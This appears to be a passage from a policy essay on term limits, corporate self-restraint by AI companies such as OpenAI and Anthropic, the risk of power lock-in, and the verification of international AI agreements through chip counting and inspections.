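None of the presidents simply ignored the constitution. China's government routinely violates the free speech clause in its constitution without amending it, but in 2018 it amended the constitution to remove the term limit on Xi Jinping's presidency. Versteeg and colleagues think that openly breaking such a clear rule would provoke more opposition than breaking a vague one.

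Popular resistance stopped far more of these attempts than courts did. Of the 15 failed amendments, 12 met unexpected opposition. In Paraguay in 2017, President Horacio Cartes had majorities in both chambers, and two former presidents from other parties supported his amendment because they wanted to run again too. After the Senate passed it, thousands protested and some set fire to part of the Congress building. One protester died. Opposition parties, journalists and the Catholic Church objected, and within weeks Cartes gave up his plan to run and Congress rejected the amendment.

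Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only national court that stopped a president from staying past his term limit, when it blocked Álvaro Uribe's attempt at a third term in 2010. Niger's court ruled against President Mamadou Tandja in 2009, and he dissolved it. Courts more often helped presidents stay in office, and played some part in about 30 percent of the successful attempts.

Extra protection in the constitution didn't always help either. Rwanda required both a three-quarters vote in each chamber and a referendum to change its presidential term limit, the kind of tiered design that Rosalind Dixon and David Landau recommend. In 2015 President Paul Kagame's supporters won both votes overwhelmingly. A high threshold can stop only a president who lacks support and can't manufacture it.

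In more than 80 percent of the 234 cases, nobody got round the term limit, though some of those presidents would have left anyway. The two-thirds success rate doesn't mean that limits usually fail, because presidents who expected to lose probably never tried. Protest doesn't always stop those who do try. In 2015 Burundi's president, Pierre Nkurunziza, won another term despite mass demonstrations and an attempted coup.

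AI could remove one cause of failure. People under an authoritarian ruler often hide their opinions, so a president may overestimate his popularity and be surprised when a small protest grows. A government that could read private messages and predict who would join a protest would misjudge its support less often. It could arrest the organisers first, or wait for a better moment.

A term limit might also hold better if leaders lose less by obeying it. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarians are more likely to leave if they can run again later, and that the opposition can grow stronger while they are away. Hungary's new eight-year limit on prime ministers instead bars Orbán permanently.

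The president could still evade the limit by governing through a placeholder, as Vladimir Putin did from 2008 to 2012. But placeholders failed in four of the six cases, and a successor has good reason to keep the office. In Ecuador, Lenín Moreno won the 2017 election with the support of his predecessor, Rafael Correa, then held a referendum that restored the limit on re-election and kept Correa from returning.

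### What AI companies did with their own limits

AI companies have also promised to restrain themselves. OpenAI gave a nonprofit board the power to dismiss its chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman. It told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Many of the employees stood to gain from a planned share sale. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

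A law firm's review later attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore good evidence about the limits of the board's power, but not about whether a board would stop a dangerous model. The board had clear legal authority, but it couldn't run OpenAI without the staff, and it gave them no specific breach to rally against, so they rallied behind Altman instead.

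Outside officials had more success. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had legal authority over the change, and after discussions with them OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. Under the version completed that October, the nonprofit holds about 26 percent of the company and can appoint and remove its directors. But the restructuring abolished the cap on investors' profits, and the two boards initially had nearly the same members. The officials protected the nonprofit's formal control, which does not ensure the nonprofit will use it.

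Anthropic promised in September 2023 to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In May 2025, shortly before releasing a model that needed stricter security, it narrowed that security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some insiders. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and replaced it with published safety goals and regular risk reports. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the world might become less safe. That may be true, but Anthropic could have foreseen it in 2023, and nobody outside the company could hold it to the original promise.

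Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees own no stake in the company. The trust's powers grew over time to include choosing a majority of the company's directors. According to the company's 2023 description, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change those powers without the trustees' consent. Trustees who dismissed a popular chief executive might therefore face opposition from investors as well as staff.

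On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that more than 100 technical employees would move to safety-related work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

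A delay that puts Anthropic far behind its competitors may still do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and its delay didn't bind anyone else.

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes this problem. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone falls behind. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said in Fortune (2026), commenting on earlier temporary slowdowns, that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Amodei's essay also calls for legislation, which could bind Anthropic's rivals too. The principles listed in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) include outside audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

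### Lock-in escape velocity

People can restore term limits and company boards after they fail, but this gets harder if those in power use each success to prepare the next. The extreme case is MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, in which ten secure years in power lead to 20 more and then 40. A government on that path would have 70 years in power after three steps and more than 10,000 after ten. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has the technology to hold power forever.

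Whether a regime escapes depends on how quickly its risk of removal falls. If the risk stayed at 1 percent a year, the regime would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 500 years. Suppose instead that the risk starts at h a year and shrinks at a rate of g a year as the regime entrenches itself. Adding up the risk over all future years gives h/g, and:

chance that nobody ever removes the regime = e^(−h/g)

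If people start with a 10 percent yearly chance of correcting a regime, and the regime reduces that chance by 2 percent a year, the regime has less than a 1 percent chance of lasting forever. If it reduces their chance by 20 percent a year, it has a 61 percent chance of lasting forever. To keep the regime's chance of lasting forever below 5 percent, people's initial yearly chance of correcting it has to be at least three times the rate at which the regime reduces that chance.

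In the past, g could not stay high for long because rulers died, their heirs wanted other things, and rebellions, foreign rivals and new inventions upset the rulers' plans. Forethought argues that advanced AI could weaken all these sources of change. It imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies. A later regime might not need to watch its citizens if it could design the minds of the next generation to support it.

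In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Jacob Watts objects that the argument seems to assume that the rulers' motives stay the same as their power grows. Members of a ruling group may quarrel or change their minds, and either would raise h. But a leader who expects this has a reason to replace colleagues with loyal machines early.

People trying to stop an entrenchment need to know how long they have. Suppose a faction's strength doubles at regular intervals, and its opponents can defeat it until it is eight times as strong as it is now. If each doubling takes two years, they have three doublings, or six years, which is enough even for a correction as slow as Robodebt's. If AI shortens the doubling time to three months, they have nine months, which is less time than many court cases take.

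### Four tests for a safeguard

A safeguard has to pass four tests to hold against a capable actor:

- The people who would resist a breach can see it, and know that others see it too.
- Someone gains by enforcing the safeguard and has power that the actor can't take away.
- The safeguard takes effect unless somebody stops it.
- It works before the actor becomes too strong to stop.

The second test requires both a motive and independence. OpenAI's directors had no personal interest in the outcome, and a staff walkout would have left them powerless. The two attorneys general did not owe their offices to OpenAI, and voters could reward them for protecting a charity. Moreno had the strongest position because he already held the presidency that Correa hoped to control.

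Resistance is difficult to organise, so it is better if the default leaves the organising to the person breaking the limit. Anthropic's 2023 promise did not do this, because training would continue unless the company itself decided to stop. A limit can also look automatic when it isn't. A president's term may end on a fixed date, but if the constitution keeps the president in office until there is a successor, delaying the election extends the term. The US Constitution prevents this by ending the president's term at noon on 20 January even if there has been no election. If nobody has qualified as president or vice president by then, the Speaker of the House is next in line.

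Passing three of the tests may not be enough. In Niger in 2009 the breach was obvious and the court ruled quickly, but the president could abolish the court. Soldiers overthrew him eight months later, but this put the army in charge. Automatic safeguards also sometimes go off by mistake, so the people affected need a quick appeal that leaves the safeguard in force until the appeal is decided.

### Checking promises about AI

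Promises about AI have trouble with the first test, because training a model leaves few signs that outsiders can see. Even a customer or supplier may not know what is happening, as Anthropic didn't know how the Pentagon used Claude. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't check that rivals are doing the same. Companies have a similar problem. Anthropic has said that for a pause to work, the leading developers would have to take part and be able to show credibly that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. One critic quoted there, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, doubts that Anthropic really wants to slow down. Verification would make the company's motives less important, because rivals could check what it did.

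Large training runs need many chips, which inspectors can count. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in the proposed halt agreement, would take one chip about 79 years. Sixteen chips would need about five years, which helps explain why the agreement is strict about larger clusters. But 300 chips would need just over three months and fit in a small warehouse. If better methods made training ten times as efficient, even 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in six months.

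*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concedes that many of the ideal technical tools don't exist yet, but argues that inspectors with enough physical access can often do the same job. They would have to visit often. If each visit independently has a 20 percent chance of exposing a secret three-month training run, monthly visits would catch it about half the time and weekly visits about 94 percent of the time. Inspectors will also miss sites they don't know about, so countries need other sources, such as records of chip sales and protected whistleblowers.

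Governments could first practise enforcing limits on their own companies. *How to pace the US frontier*, a post by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. A government can send inspectors into data centres in its own country without negotiating with a rival, and what they learn would make an international agreement easier to design. Capability limits like those OpenAI proposes would be harder to check, because counting chips doesn't show what a model can do.

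A promise about how someone will use a future advantage is even harder to check. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. Even if its leaders were sincere, later leaders might not be, and power might change the current ones. A penalty that deters the country today might also become trivial. Suppose a country with a yearly output of $30 trillion deposits $1 trillion abroad, which it will lose if it breaks its promise. If AI multiplies its output by ten, the deposit falls from over 3 percent of a year's output to about 0.3 percent.

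Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to attack in this way, even if it later wanted to. These pass the tests better than a public promise because they don't rely on anyone punishing a country that has become too strong to punish. But the most effective versions may depend on technology that doesn't exist yet, and a country that gives up a capability also loses its legitimate uses.

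AI might eventually enforce a treaty. Forethought points out that both countries would first have to verify that every military and police AI on each side was aligned with the treaty, which would require understanding a model's inner workings far better than anyone does now. Until then, partial reassurance may prevent a war. Patell and Guest note that a rival may doubt that the United States will get a decisive lead, or may expect to catch up later. Such a rival needs only enough reassurance to make attacking first look like the worse choice, not a permanent guarantee.
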